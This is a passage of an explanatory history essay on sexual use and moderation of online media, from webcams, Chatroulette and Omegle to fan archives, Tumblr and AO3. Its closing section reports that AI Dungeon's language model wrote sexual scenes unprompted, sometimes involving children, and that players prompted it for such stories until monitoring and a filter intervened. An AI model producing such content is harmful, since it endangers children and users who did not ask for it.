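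The opposing argument is that the company only supplies a neutral tool, because the model responds to a user's request using patterns learned from other people's work. A lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025) expects courts to extend the protection as far as they can, and notes that some have already excused companies whose algorithms treat all content alike. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI companies this protection, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

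Two March 2026 rulings in lawsuits against Meta suggest where courts may limit Section 230 protection. In *Bouck*, investors sued over fraudulent advertisements that they said Meta's AI had helped to write. The judge would not apply Section 230 if Meta's tools "literally" generated the images and text, as quoted in Katten's *Kattison Avenue* (2026). In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained mainly that Meta's algorithms had spread other people's content, and Section 230 protected the company. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reports that the *Bouck* investors later lost anyway, because federal securities law overrode their claims.

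The *Bouck* ruling also came early in the case, when the judge had to assume that the investors' allegations were true. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds that courts are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 protection to AI at that stage. Courts have not yet settled how much a user's prompt reduces the company's responsibility.

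Section 230 is no defence to a federal charge of producing obscene or child sexual abuse material, whether a person or an AI model made it. A website that only hosts an AI picture a user generated elsewhere has the same protection from civil claims as one that hosts a photograph. But if the website's own model made the picture, the company may have to defend it as its own work.

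## Webcams and video chat

A site can review uploaded pictures before publishing them and take them down later, but it can do neither with a live video call, because the viewer sees everything as it happens and usually no copy remains. People began making such calls over the internet in the early 1990s with CU-SeeMe, a free program from Cornell University. Home users had no fixed internet address for others to call, so they connected to a shared computer called a reflector, where everyone could see everyone else.

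Sexual use followed quickly. According to Salon's *Microsoft.orgy* (1998), a Japanese couple had sex in front of viewers on Cornell's own reflector in 1994. Reflectors with a lot of nudity drew enough users to overload their host computers. When a reflector crashed or its administrators closed it, its regulars moved to another.

In April 1996 Jennifer Ringley, a student at Dickinson College in Pennsylvania, started JenniCam, a one-way webcam site that posted a new still picture of her dormitory room every few minutes. Visitors mostly saw an empty room or Ringley at her computer, but she left the camera on when she undressed or had sex. She later charged subscribers for more frequent pictures and closed the site at the end of 2003 after PayPal cancelled her account over the nudity.

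### The price of a paid session

By then, other sites employed professional performers. *Sex Sells* (Rose, 1997) profiled Seth Warshavsky, whose Internet Entertainment Group (IEG) ran live strip shows from a loft in Seattle. Warshavsky had run telephone sex lines, and he moved to the web in January 1996, a few months after an FCC advisory threatened the long-distance billing that the lines relied on. He had tried CU-SeeMe and disliked the results, so he copied a Vancouver site that showed live video from a strip club.

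A customer paid $49.95 for half an hour, more than a typical adult site charged for a month. IEG's performers earned $20 an hour however many people were watching. About 300 other websites sold the company's live video and other ready-made products, and kept 35% of the revenue.

| Half-hour show sold through a partner site | One viewer | Five viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers pay | $49.95 | $249.75 |
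| Partner site keeps | $17.48 | $87.41 |
| Performer earns | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Left for IEG | $22.47 | $152.34 |

IEG still had to pay for the studio, the computers and any charges that customers disputed. It also paid performers when nobody was watching, and showed recordings until someone logged on. Even so, performers' wages were small compared with revenue. Warshavsky expected revenue of $20 million in 1997, and live video brought in 40% of the company's income, or about $8 million. Keeping a woman on each of the four sets day and night would have cost about $700,000 a year. The revenue figures come from Warshavsky, who was hoping to sell shares in the company. IEG folded a few years later amid lawsuits.

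Customers could phone the performers during a show. One performer told Rose that more men asked her to wave than to show her bottom, because they wanted to know that she was live. A recording could not respond to such requests, which helps to explain the price of the live shows.

Performers on later webcam sites such as Chaturbate, which opened in 2011, broadcast from home instead of from a studio. Anyone can watch the public shows, and viewers tip with tokens they buy from the site, which keeps roughly half of the money. Performers now earn nothing for an hour in which nobody pays.

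### Changes to mainstream software

Live shows gave adult companies a reason to improve internet video. At first, IEG's customers had to download a program called StreamWorks, close their browser, install the program and restart the browser. IEG's programmers spent about a month writing software that sent video straight to the customer's computer, and income from live video rose by 30%. American Heritage reports that another company, Virtual Dreams, put half of its $700,000 monthly profit into its interactive technology. Neither account names a mainstream product that used the results.

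Coopersmith offers two examples of sexual demand changing software that the general public used. One is Webcam32, a program that put pictures from a home camera on a web page. It gained a chat room because people who used it for sex asked for one. This is direct evidence of influence, though on a small feature. AOL had already offered chat rooms for years, and people watching webcams for other reasons might also have wanted to type messages to the owner.

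Coopersmith's other example is an adults-only directory in NetMeeting, the video-calling program that Microsoft gave away with Windows. Microsoft had distributed about 50 million copies by mid-1998. Microsoft published a directory of users' current internet addresses instead of running a reflector, and two people who found each other in the directory connected directly. Microsoft carried none of the video, so sexual use no longer overloaded anyone's computer.

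NetMeeting sent new users to Microsoft's directory by default, and many of them found it full of people looking for sex. Salon describes a setting that let people label themselves "personal," "business" or "adult-only", but no separate adult directory. The writer of Microsoft's official NetMeeting book said the label didn't seem to work. Coopersmith may be describing the same label, or something Microsoft added later. A smaller rival, ICUII, set up separate rooms for general, adult and gay users, and blocked people who ignored a warning. Observers suspected Microsoft didn't do the same because an official adult section would look like approval.

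Tim Dorcey, one of CU-SeeMe's creators, thought that sexual early adopters were holding the technology back. Many of the keenest users mainly wanted sex, which put off other people, and as those people left, the share of users who wanted sex grew. If 20 of a service's 100 users want sex and half of the other 80 leave, that share rises from a fifth to a third, and the next newcomer is more likely to leave too.

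Salon reported that one man trying to demonstrate Microsoft's NetMeeting to an executive kept getting calls from strangers who wanted to masturbate, and that a family gave up the program because of what they saw in its directory. Microsoft's product manager responded that most questions about sex came from reporters, and that businesses liked being able to work on a shared document. Nobody counted how many people stopped using NetMeeting because of its sexual uses.

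### Chatroulette and Omegle

In 2009 two teenagers built free websites that paired strangers at random. Leif K-Brooks, an 18-year-old in Vermont, launched Omegle as a text service in March and added video the following year. Andrey Ternovskiy, a 17-year-old in Moscow, launched Chatroulette in November. Users who disliked a partner could click "Next" to get another.

Chatroulette had nearly a million visitors in January 2010. *SafeVchat* (Xing, Liang and colleagues, 2011), which used data from Ternovskiy, reports an estimated 6.3 million by July. Many laptops had built-in cameras by then, so the site did not need sexual users to create a market for equipment.

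The first counts of sexual exposure on Chatroulette date from early 2010, when the site already had a large audience. Zuckerman's *ChatRoulette survey (long bookmark)* reports that the Web Ecology Project sampled 201 sessions and found that most people were curious or wanted to talk, while genitals appeared in 5% to 8% of sessions. The analytics company RJMetrics took a larger sample of 2,883 sessions, and MediaPost reports that one in eight was R-rated or worse. According to Liebelt's *Study of Chatroulette Investigates User Demographics*, the company's definition covered people who appeared to be naked, displayed explicit nudity or seemed to be committing a lewd act.

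| Service | Sample | Sexual share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatroulette, early 2010 (Web Ecology Project) | 201 sessions | 5–8% |
| Chatroulette, 2010 (RJMetrics) | 2,883 sessions | 13% |
| Omegle on phones, 2013 | 218 sessions of a minute or more | 26% |
| Chatroulette, 2020 (company figure) | Millions of interactions a month | Just over 3% |

The Omegle figure comes from *Understanding User Behavior at Scale in a Mobile Video Chat Application*, by Tian, Li and colleagues, who built an Android app that connected to the site. They chose Android because Apple's approval process effectively ruled out an app with indecent content. Their 26% is too high to stand for all sessions, because only 0.5% of the 1.7 million sessions lasted at least a minute, and some of the long sexual ones probably suited both people. The researchers also counted a session if a single snapshot showed someone exposing themselves;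 15% of the individual snapshots did.

When 13% of a site's users engage in sexual behavior, they are hard to avoid because people change partners constantly. Someone who clicks through ten random partners has about a 75% chance of meeting at least one of them. If the share is 3%, the chance is still about 26%. On the Android app, 80% of sessions lasted less than five seconds, and 42% of users had more than 100 sessions in three weeks.

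Xing and colleagues write that this exposure drove other users away and kept such sites from becoming as popular as they could have been. They do not measure how many users left because of it, and some would have left anyway once the novelty wore off. Others may have come partly to see what would appear. The Web Ecology Project expected explicit content to decline because most users were not looking for it, but Zuckerman pointed out that users who stayed clothed might still be curious about it.

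### How SafeVchat detected offenders

Many of the people who saw this material were children. Xing and colleagues watched Chatroulette on a typical Saturday night and estimated that as many as 20% to 30% of its users were minors, although users had to confirm that they were at least 16. The site had a "Report" button and paid people to check the reported images, but pranksters reported innocent users and many offenders went unreported.

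SafeVchat automatically decided which users the human reviewers should look at. Video passed directly between users, so Chatroulette's server could only take occasional screenshots. SafeVchat used three from each user, taken ten seconds apart.

1. It set aside users sitting in the dark and sent them a warning.
2. It compared screenshots to find the part of the picture that had moved, and measured how much of that area was bare skin other than the face. In one example the share was 14% for a normal user and 94% for an offender.
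3. It looked for a face, eyes, a nose, a mouth and an upper body. Offenders usually hid their faces, so any of these counted as evidence that a user was behaving normally.
4. It combined the evidence into a single score.

For the skin measurement, the researchers used three definitions of skin colour, because webcams and poor lighting could make skin look pink, brown, blue or even green. They merged the three results into one score, *S*, which is zero for a user with average skin exposure, and calculated the probability *p* that the user was an offender:

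log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −0.775 + 1.114 *S*

An average user therefore has a probability of about 32%. A user one standard deviation above average on all three measures has an *S* of about 1.1 and a probability of 61%.

SafeVchat combined this result with the other evidence using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method that can leave some belief unassigned. In the paper's example, a detector finds a face, which gives 0.95 to "normal" and leaves 0.05 unassigned. The skin measurement gives 0.87 to "normal" and 0.13 to "offender". Multiplying the pairs gives 0.87 for normal, 0.0065 for offender and 0.1235 for contradictory combinations. The method discards the contradictions and rescales the rest, which gives a belief of 0.993 that the user is normal.

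The system kept the most favourable of a user's three screenshots, which protected someone whose hand or cigarette smoke had briefly hidden their face. An offender could presumably exploit this by showing his face for a moment.

The researchers had screenshots of 20,000 users. They removed dark and static images, which left 15,000 users, and tested SafeVchat on half of them. About 70% of the people it flagged were offenders, whether it was set to catch half of all offenders or nearly all. PicBlock, a commercial filter for pornographic websites, caught 39% of offenders in a random sample of 1,000 unfiltered screenshots, and only about 25% of the people it flagged were offenders. For every 100 offenders, PicBlock would catch 39 and wrongly flag 115 other people, while SafeVchat, set to catch 90, would wrongly flag about 39.

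SafeVchat was accurate enough to shorten the reviewers' queue but not to ban people by itself. It took 0.88 seconds per user, so one computer would have needed more than seven hours to check the 30,000 people who were typically online. Chatroulette introduced newer AI moderation in 2020, and Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) gives the site's estimate that a little more than 3% of interactions were explicit.

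### Why Omegle closed

Omegle let people use the site without an account or an age check. Its founder, Leif K-Brooks, said that he had expanded monitoring in 2020 and that the site's reports had led to arrests. The site also carried advertisements for pornography. He defended them as a way to send adults who came for sex somewhere more suitable.

In 2014 Omegle paired an 11-year-old American girl with a Canadian man in his thirties, who forced her to send him sexual images for about three years. She sued the company in Oregon in 2021 under the initials A.M., arguing that Omegle was defective because it matched children with adults. In July 2022 a federal judge let the claim proceed despite Section 230, because it concerned Omegle's design rather than what its users had said. A federal court in Florida had dismissed a similar case under Section 230 that January.

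The Oregon case ended in a settlement in November 2023, and K-Brooks closed Omegle the same month. A.M. has said the closure was part of the settlement. In his farewell letter, K-Brooks thanked her for showing him the harm the site had done to people, but he also blamed the expense and stress of fighting misuse. If he had kept the site open, other victims could have brought the same claim, and age checks would have ended the instant, anonymous access that attracted many of its users.

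### Deaf users and video relay

Deaf people also had a strong reason to want video calls. To telephone a hearing person in the United States, a deaf caller typed on a text telephone, and an operator read the words aloud. With video relay, the caller signs by video to an interpreter, who speaks to the hearing person by telephone and signs the reply. The FCC began to support video relay in 2000 from a fund that telephone companies pay into, and the provider Sorenson started giving away videophones in 2003.

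A reader commenting on Techdirt's *Videoconferencing Is A Nice-To-Have, Not A Need-To-Have* explained that text telephones suit people who are comfortable with written English, but that some deaf adults are not. Another reader still did not understand why the interpreter needed video. American Sign Language has its own grammar, so for many people who grew up signing, typing English means using a second language.

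The fund paid relay companies by the minute, so longer calls earned them more, as on Minitel. In 2009 American prosecutors charged 26 people over schemes to bill the fund for sham calls.

Deaf callers' early use of video makes sense if early adopters are people with a strong need that existing media meet poorly. It is hard to explain by a special connection between sex and new media. The need-based explanation also covers sexual users, the gay men who told Salon that NetMeeting helped them meet people abroad, and companies that wanted to save on travel. According to MIT Technology Review's *Can You See Me Now?*, videoconferencing sales reached $530 million in 2003.

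The comparison between deaf and sexual users has limits. Relay calls were free to deaf users, so their enthusiasm does not show what they would have paid, while IEG's customers paid $1.67 a minute. Sexual users also adopted internet video several years earlier, perhaps because a strip show is still recognisable at a few frames a second, while signing becomes hard to follow. Once deaf people adopted video, they used it to call interpreters and people they knew, so they gave other users no reason to leave.

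### Skype, FaceTime and Zoom

Mainstream video calling probably owed little to either group. Skype began in 2003 as a voice service from the founders of the file-sharing program Kazaa, and added video in 2006. Apple introduced FaceTime with a new iPhone in 2010. Eric Yuan founded Zoom in 2011 after leaving Cisco, where he had worked on the business conferencing service Webex. All three benefited from broadband and cheap cameras, which people were buying for many other reasons. By July 2010, according to Godinez's *Video chat comes closer to the mainstream*, video calls were arriving on phones, game consoles and hotel meeting-room screens, and video phone-sex companies were only one of several kinds of provider.

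Tian and colleagues note that Skype, Google+ and Facebook connected people who already knew each other. They therefore avoided most of the trouble Microsoft had with NetMeeting's open directory. Their designers may not have learned this from NetMeeting, though, since most people want to call friends, relatives and colleagues.

Both groups influenced these services once they existed. Apple's launch film for FaceTime included a couple signing to each other, and Zoom added a separate view for sign-language interpreters in 2022. In the spring of 2020, when millions started using Zoom during the pandemic, strangers broke into open meetings and often showed pornography. That April, Zoom made passwords and waiting rooms the default for many users.

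## Fan, gay and transgender communities online

Deaf callers adopted video because the ordinary telephone served them badly. Television fans, gay men, lesbians and transgender people took up home video and computer networks early for similar reasons, and most were not looking for pornography. But many wrote or talked about sex, which brought them into conflict with the companies whose services they used.

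### Fan videos

A fan video, or vid, sets clips from a show or film to a song in order to comment on the characters. *Women, Star Trek, and the early development of fannish vidding* (Coppa, 2008) traces the form to 1975, when a *Star Trek* fan called Kandy Fong turned discarded pieces of film into slides and showed them at a club meeting in time with a comic song. By about 1980 fans were editing vids on video recorders, which required two machines at a time when very few American households had one.

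The vidder timed the song with a stopwatch, because a recorder's counter rarely matched real time, and measured every clip in advance. She then copied the clips from one machine to the other in their final order. Each time she pressed the button, the tape rolled back slightly, by an amount that varied between machines. In the early days she could add the song only after the last clip, so small errors built up unnoticed. If each of 40 clips ran a quarter of a second too long, the last would start almost ten seconds late.

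Recorders designed for editing could cost thousands of dollars, so vidders, most of whom were women, formed groups that shared equipment and taught newcomers. Coppa points out that many leading *Star Trek* fans had scientific training, and that Mary Van Deusen, who taught scores of others to make vids, worked in IBM's research division.

Desire was a common subject. In one of her slide shows, Fong hints that Mr Spock is attracted to both Captain Kirk and Nurse Chapel, and romances between male characters, which fans call slash, became a lasting branch of vidding. But these women wanted recorders so they could make their own videos, and they were far too few to affect sales. They were editing other people's footage at home some 25 years before YouTube, though Coppa does not argue that YouTube's founders learned from them.

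### Japanese animation on tape

Other fans used video recorders to build a distribution network. In 1976 a few Japanese community television stations in the United States showed subtitled cartoons about giant robots, and science fiction fans in Los Angeles taped them. Some of these fans founded the first American club for Japanese animation, or anime, in May 1977, according to *Progress Against the Law* (Leonard, 2004). They traded tapes with fans in New York, where stations showed different series, and sent *Star Trek* to pen pals in Japan in exchange for cartoons. American recorders could play the Japanese tapes because both countries used the same broadcast standard.

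Each copy looked worse than the one it was made from, and by the early 1980s some members were watching tapes 15 to 20 copies removed from the original. Most tapes had no subtitles, so fans sold booklets of translated dialogue for two or three dollars, and viewers tried to read along.

The first known fansub, a tape subtitled by fans, was an episode of *Lupin III* from about 1986. The equipment cost around $4,000 and an episode took more than 100 hours. A genlock synchronised a home computer with the video signal so that the computer's text appeared over the picture, while another recorder taped the result. Fansubs became established from 1989, as suitable computers spread. A viewer typically posted blank tapes and a stamped envelope to a distributor, who returned the tapes with episodes on them. Many fansubs carried a request to stop copying once an American company had licensed the show.

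Leonard argues that this copying, which infringed copyright, created the American market for anime. Japanese studios had failed to interest Hollywood and had largely given up by 1982. Fans kept the tapes circulating, and several later founded anime companies. Noh, in *Global Fandom*, also thinks anime spread abroad largely because of fansubs.

Tape trading probably helped, but fansubs cannot explain all of the growth. *Robotech*, a commercial hit, reached American television in 1985, before the first known fansub. Its producer, Carl Macek, had discovered anime partly through a fan club that met in his shop, so fans influenced the series, but not through fansubs. Leonard also relied heavily on interviews with people who had done the copying and had reason to remember it as useful.

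### Mailing lists and FanFiction.Net

Women brought this kind of fandom to the internet in the early 1990s, according to Horbinski, who drew on oral histories. They met on Usenet, ran their own mailing lists and built web archives for fanworks, which are stories, art and videos that fans base on existing books, films or shows. Arduinna (2012), in *Fandom 1994-2000-ish/Part Three*, recalls that there were only two ways to own a proper mailing list in the mid-1990s, one of which required a connection to a university.

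After 1999, fans increasingly moved to websites owned by companies or individuals outside their circle. These sites were easier to use, but their owners controlled what stayed online. FanFiction.Net, a free archive that opened in 1998, deleted its explicit stories in September 2002. *Moving Across Lands* (Fiesler and Dym, 2020) includes one writer's account that the site went offline to mark the anniversary of the September 11 attacks and came back without the explicit stories.

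Some writers left FanFiction.Net, and a separate archive for adult fan fiction opened the same year. The site still kept growing and held more than 6 million stories by 2020, so it did not need explicit stories to succeed. Fiesler and Dym suggest that many dissatisfied writers stayed until a better archive existed.

### LiveJournal's deletions

LiveJournal combined personal blogs with group discussions and let users restrict a post to chosen friends. This suited fans who did not want relatives or employers to read their stories. In May 2007, LiveJournal suspended about 500 journals after the campaign group Warriors for Innocence complained that the site was sheltering paedophiles.

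LiveJournal's staff chose which journals to suspend based on the interests listed in their profiles, such as rape and incest, which a novelist or a survivor might list as well as an abuser. The suspended journals included *Harry Potter* fan fiction, support groups for survivors and a group discussing Nabokov's *Lolita*. Fans named the episode Strikethrough, after the line that LiveJournal drew through the names of suspended journals. The chief executive apologised within days and restored many of the journals, but in August the company banned two artists over explicit *Harry Potter* drawings.

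Fiesler and Dym interviewed 28 fans in 2015 and surveyed 1,886 more in 2018. LiveJournal was the only site where most of the respondents who had left gave its policies as a reason. Participants' memories were not always accurate. One said the company had never apologised, though it had, and others connected the crackdown with LiveJournal's Russian owner, which bought the site after the crackdown, in December 2007.

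The deletions also look less decisive because respondents' use of LiveJournal did not drop noticeably until 2010 or 2011. Fiesler and Dym attribute the delay to the lack of a suitable alternative. A fan who moved alone lost her readers, and one interviewee remembered friends who refused to move until everybody else did. This is the problem of critical mass again, except that an existing community had to reach it together on a new site.

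Even successful moves caused losses. About 80% of respondents said people had lost track of one another, and 60% had seen content disappear. The true losses were probably greater, because the survey was unlikely to reach fans who had given up altogether.

### The Archive of Our Own

The novelist Naomi Novik proposed the Archive of Our Own (AO3) on 17 May 2007, twelve days before LiveJournal began the Strikethrough suspensions that fans often credit with prompting it. The immediate cause was FanLib, a commercial fan fiction company. In *An Archive of Their Own*, Fiesler (2016) describes the objection that a group of men planned to profit from stories that mostly women had been sharing for free. LiveJournal's deletions then gave fans a second reason to want servers of their own. They set up a nonprofit, the Organization for Transformative Works, and opened the archive to the public in 2009.

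AO3 removes illegal material, harassment, plagiarism and advertising, but it relies on labels rather than removing stories for being explicit or offensive.

1. The author chooses a rating, from "General Audiences" to "Explicit", or leaves the story unrated. Visitors who are not logged in must confirm that they want to see adult material before opening an explicit story.
2. The author must deal with four standard warnings, for graphic violence, the death of a major character, rape and underage sex. She can apply them, state that none applies, or decline to say. Readers understand that the last choice means the story could contain any of these.
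3. The author adds any other tags she likes, in her own words.

Tags that writers make up themselves would normally make searching difficult, because people describe the same thing in different ways. AO3 volunteers called tag wranglers link the variants by hand. In an example from Georgia Tech, they connected "mermaid", "merman" and "merfolk" to "merpeople", so a search for any of these terms finds them all. Writers can keep their own wording, and readers can use the linked tags to find or avoid a subject.

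Fiesler, Shannon Morrison and Amy Bruckman interviewed six of the site's developers and designers, five staff members of the nonprofit and 17 users. They found that several features were compromises between values fans held strongly. Warnings let the archive accept nearly everything while giving readers a way to protect themselves. "Orphaning" lets a writer protect her privacy by removing her name from a story, while keeping the story available.

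Fiesler discloses that she has served on the nonprofit's legal committee since 2009, and the interviewees had used or built the site. Their praise is good evidence of why it suited them, but weaker evidence for Georgia Tech's statement that harassment there was "almost nonexistent". Fans of colour have since campaigned for the nonprofit to do more about racist abuse.

AO3 grew from about 2 million works in early 2016 to 5.5 million in January 2020. It depends on donations, and Lady Science's *How Desire Built One of the Best Information Archives Online* attributes the archive's tolerance of taboo subjects to its freedom from investors and advertisers. A community that wrote a lot about sex built this lasting piece of technology to keep control of its work, and nobody was selling the stories.

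### Gay and transgender networks

Gay men and lesbians were organising online well before most of these fans. In October 1983 the programmer Steve Dyer started the Usenet group net.motss, later renamed soc.motss. "Motss" stood for "members of the same sex", a deliberately dull name at a time when about half of American states still outlawed gay sex. Usenet passed messages from one computer to another, and each machine's administrator could refuse to carry a group. Most readers worked or studied at universities and technology companies, and their messages usually carried an employer's or university's address, so taking part could be risky.

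Bulletin boards offered more privacy. According to Dame-Griff's *How Computers Transformed LGBTQ Life*, a list published in August 1988 contained 199 gay and lesbian boards. Most callers lived within the board's area code, where calls were cheap, and used the boards to chat and to plan fundraisers and local meetings. From the mid-1980s some boards specialised in AIDS, and activists used them to send information to patients, carers and doctors.

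GenderNet, the first bulletin board for transgender people, opened in 1984. It was receiving more than 3,000 calls a month by 1985, according to Hana Frluckaj's review of *The Two Revolutions*, Avery Dame-Griff's history of the transgender internet. Many transgender people had previously relied on printed newsletters, which a relative might find in the post. The early users were mostly white, middle-class people with technical jobs, and Dame-Griff writes that bulletin boards remained niche even among transgender people.

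The subscription services had larger audiences and stricter rules. CompuServe placed its transgender forum, GenderLine, in a section on human sexuality that it treated as a source of medical and psychological support. But AOL, which marketed itself to families, banned the words "transsexual" and "transvestite" because it considered them adult concepts, Dame-Griff says in an interview excerpted by Bunk. Assigned Media's *For 'Love and Knowledge'* also lists "transgender" as banned, although Dame-Griff says AOL had not yet noticed that word.

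AOL's ban on certain words affected support groups as well as pornography, because both used the same vocabulary. Transgender members organised against the ban and argued that, as paying customers, they had a right to their own rooms. A 2025 review of *The Two Revolutions* reports that by 1994 AOL's terms of service allowed the vocabulary of what people then called the gender community. The members' group, which the Queer Digital History Project's *Transgender Community Forum* dates to 1991, became an official forum with two chat rooms for up to 48 people each.

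While AOL charged by the hour, it also had a financial reason to keep the forum. In *Avery Dame-Griff* (2023), a discussion on the online community The WELL, internet historian Kevin Driscoll recalls the book's finding that the forum had generated thousands of dollars a month. The forum lost influence after AOL switched to a flat rate.

Dame-Griff argues that the transgender movement would not exist in its present form without the internet, and that transgender users also shaped the internet. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. In 2001 one directory listed 2,771 transgender home pages in a single section of the free web host Geocities, and many of their owners had no local group to join. The best example of transgender users shaping the internet is AOL's rule change, which mattered a great deal to its transgender members but did not alter how the service worked for anyone else.

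### Grindr

Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, was an early success on location-aware smartphones. Joel Simkhai launched it in March 2009, eight months after Apple opened its app store and began selling an iPhone with GPS. The app showed a grid of other users' photographs, with the nearest first.

Earlier phone services had used location mainly to help friends find each other. Grindr used it to introduce strangers, which was especially useful to gay men. If one man in 30 in a neighbourhood is gay and nothing about him shows it, approaching men at random will nearly always fail and may be dangerous. In 2012 Tinder brought this way of meeting nearby strangers to a mass audience. Grindr had released a similar app for everyone, Blendr, in 2011, but it never became nearly as popular.

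Grindr's users also encountered the dangers of location data early. The app shows how far away other users are, and distances measured from three places are usually enough to locate someone, because the three circles they define meet at a single point. In 2014 researchers showed that they could locate users this way without going near them, by sending the app false positions. Grindr then hid distances in countries such as Egypt, where the police were arresting gay men. In 2021 Norway's data protection authority fined the company 65 million kroner for passing users' data to advertisers without valid consent.

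### Tumblr's ban

By the 2010s many fans and young transgender people had gathered on Tumblr, a blogging site where users could post under invented names and share one another's pictures. On 3 December 2018, about two weeks after Apple removed Tumblr's app from its store, Tumblr announced a ban on most adult images, starting on 17 December. The ban covered pictures of sex acts, real genitals and "female-presenting nipples", with exceptions for subjects such as breastfeeding, surgery and art. Written erotica was still allowed.

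Tumblr used a classifier, a model trained to sort images into categories, to find banned images. Users reported that it flagged patent drawings and cartoons, and it also flagged images that Tumblr had posted as examples of what it would permit. Even a low error rate produces many wrong flags when most images are innocent. If 50,000 of a million images are explicit, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 45,000 explicit images and 19,000 innocent ones, so about 30% of its flags will be wrong. Tumblr let users appeal to a human reviewer but did not publish an error rate.

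In a thread that the blogger goth_is_not_emo reposted, Fiesler warned that earlier bans had driven fans away from FanFiction.Net and essentially killed LiveJournal as a home for fandom. Visits to Tumblr fell from 521 million in December 2018 to 370 million in February 2019, according to the analytics company Similarweb. This widely reported 29% drop is partly due to February being shorter. Visits per day fell by about 21%.

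The figures do not separate fans from people who had come for pornography, and many fans stayed. Fiesler and Dym had found many who hated Tumblr but saw no alternative. Verizon, which owned the site, sold it in August 2019 for reportedly less than $3 million. Yahoo had paid $1.1 billion for it in 2013. The ban cannot explain most of that loss, because Yahoo had written off $712 million by 2016.

The evidence on who was affected comes mainly from small studies. Oliver Haimson, Dame-Griff and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had blogged about their gender transitions on Tumblr. They valued seeing bodies like their own and being able to change how they presented themselves away from relatives and coworkers. The rule about "female-presenting" chests was supposed to exempt pictures of surgical results, but applying it required a person or software to judge someone's gender from a photograph.

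In Fiesler and Dym's survey, which recruited heavily through Tumblr, only 24% of the fans described themselves as heterosexual, so a mistake that affected all fans equally would have affected mostly people who were not heterosexual. New York City's human rights commission investigated whether the ban had discriminated against gay and transgender users, and in a 2022 settlement Tumblr agreed to review its moderation for bias. That November it allowed nudity again, but not explicit sex. Matt Mullenweg, the chief executive of Tumblr's new owner, had explained that app stores and card companies made it impractical to return to the old rules.

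### The scraping of AO3

AO3 had avoided most of these pressures, but people and programs could still read its public stories. In 2023 fans noticed that Sudowrite, a writing tool built on OpenAI's models, could use the conventions of the Omegaverse, a sexual genre that fan writers had invented. This suggested that the models had been trained on fan fiction. In December 2022 AO3 had asked Common Crawl, which publishes a large collection of web pages often used to train AI, to stop copying its site, but the request did not affect pages already collected.

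In the spring of 2025 a user called nyuuzyou posted a dataset of about 12.6 million AO3 works on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. It contained most of the archive. Many entries included ratings, warnings and tags as well as the text, so a developer could use years of labelling by authors and volunteers to pick out particular kinds of stories, including explicit ones.

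The Organization for Transformative Works sent a copyright complaint, and Hugging Face disabled access to the dataset. The uploader contested the complaint and put copies on other sites. It is unclear whether anyone trained a commercial model on the dataset.

Many writers were angry that a stranger had taken stories they had given away on the understanding that nobody would profit from them. Some deleted their work, and others restricted it to people with AO3 accounts, since the dataset had left out stories with that setting. The restriction makes bulk copying harder, but it also keeps out casual readers and does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

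## AI Dungeon and hobbyist language models

Years before fan writers found their stories in AI training data, players of the text adventure game AI Dungeon were writing fiction with a language model, and much of it was sexual. A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University in Utah, had been playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers, a game in which a human referee describes the world and the players say what their characters do. The essay *2019* traces AI Dungeon to a hackathon in the spring of that year, where Walton set out to replace the referee with a computer.

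In December 2019, Walton released a much better version built on GPT-2, a model that the AI company OpenAI had made public. Programmers had to write every outcome of older text adventures in advance, but an AI Dungeon player could type anything and the model would continue the story. In Walton's example, a player hands a dragon a pastry and the two open a bakery. According to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*, 100,000 people played in the first week and more than a million within six weeks. Walton co-founded the company Latitude to run the game.

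In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, which was 116 times larger than GPT-2, to AI Dungeon. At the time, OpenAI gave direct access only to people it had approved, but anyone could subscribe to AI Dungeon for $10 a month. In an August 2020 MetaFilter discussion, *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word*, one commenter recommended the subscription to readers who wanted to try GPT-3. The game therefore gave many people their first chance to write whatever they liked to a large language model, more than two years before ChatGPT.

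Branwen (2020), in *GPT-3*, a long collection of experiments with the model, explains that Latitude had trained AI Dungeon's version of GPT-3 further on text adventures and sent it only about the last 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of a story. To stop people from using the game as a cheap way to access GPT-3, Latitude also had the older GPT-2 write the first reply to any custom opening.

### Sexual stories before the filter

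Players soon discovered that the game wrote fluently about sex. Others complained that it did so unprompted, for instance after they tried to travel by mounting a dragon. Walton acknowledged the problem within days of the launch, and Latitude later added a "safe mode" that blocked suggestions containing certain words. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that some players thought this improved the erotic writing, because the model turned to analogies and euphemisms. OpenAI required most of its customers to filter out sexual content but had exempted Latitude.

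A player who later analysed 188,000 adventures found words suggesting explicit sex in 31% of them. Players had reported from the game's first months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude's staff banned people they caught producing such material on purpose. But in February 2021 Walton told Utah Business that the company did not intend to police players' stories and preferred to help people avoid what they didn't want to see.

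### The filter of April 2021

OpenAI and Latitude disagree about who acted first. OpenAI told WIRED that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some players were prompting the game to write sexual stories about children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "This is not the future for AI that any of us want." AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* says that Latitude noticed early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and approached OpenAI. Both accounts could be true if Latitude had seen the published stories and OpenAI's system then found private ones.

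Latitude says OpenAI gave it a choice between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked ordinary sex scenes and fantasy violence. Latitude built its own, fearing that OpenAI would otherwise cut off its access.

On 26 April Latitude switched on a test version of its filter. Players whose stories triggered it saw a message that the AI did not know what to say, and they began to guess why. The next day Latitude explained that the filter was meant to detect sexual content involving minors, and that the game would still allow consensual adult content. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* quotes Latitude admitting that it had not warned the community.

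The filter also stopped innocent stories. Mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning, probably because the software reacted to the age regardless of what it described. Some of the first bans were automatic, and Latitude later admitted that it had banned people by mistake.

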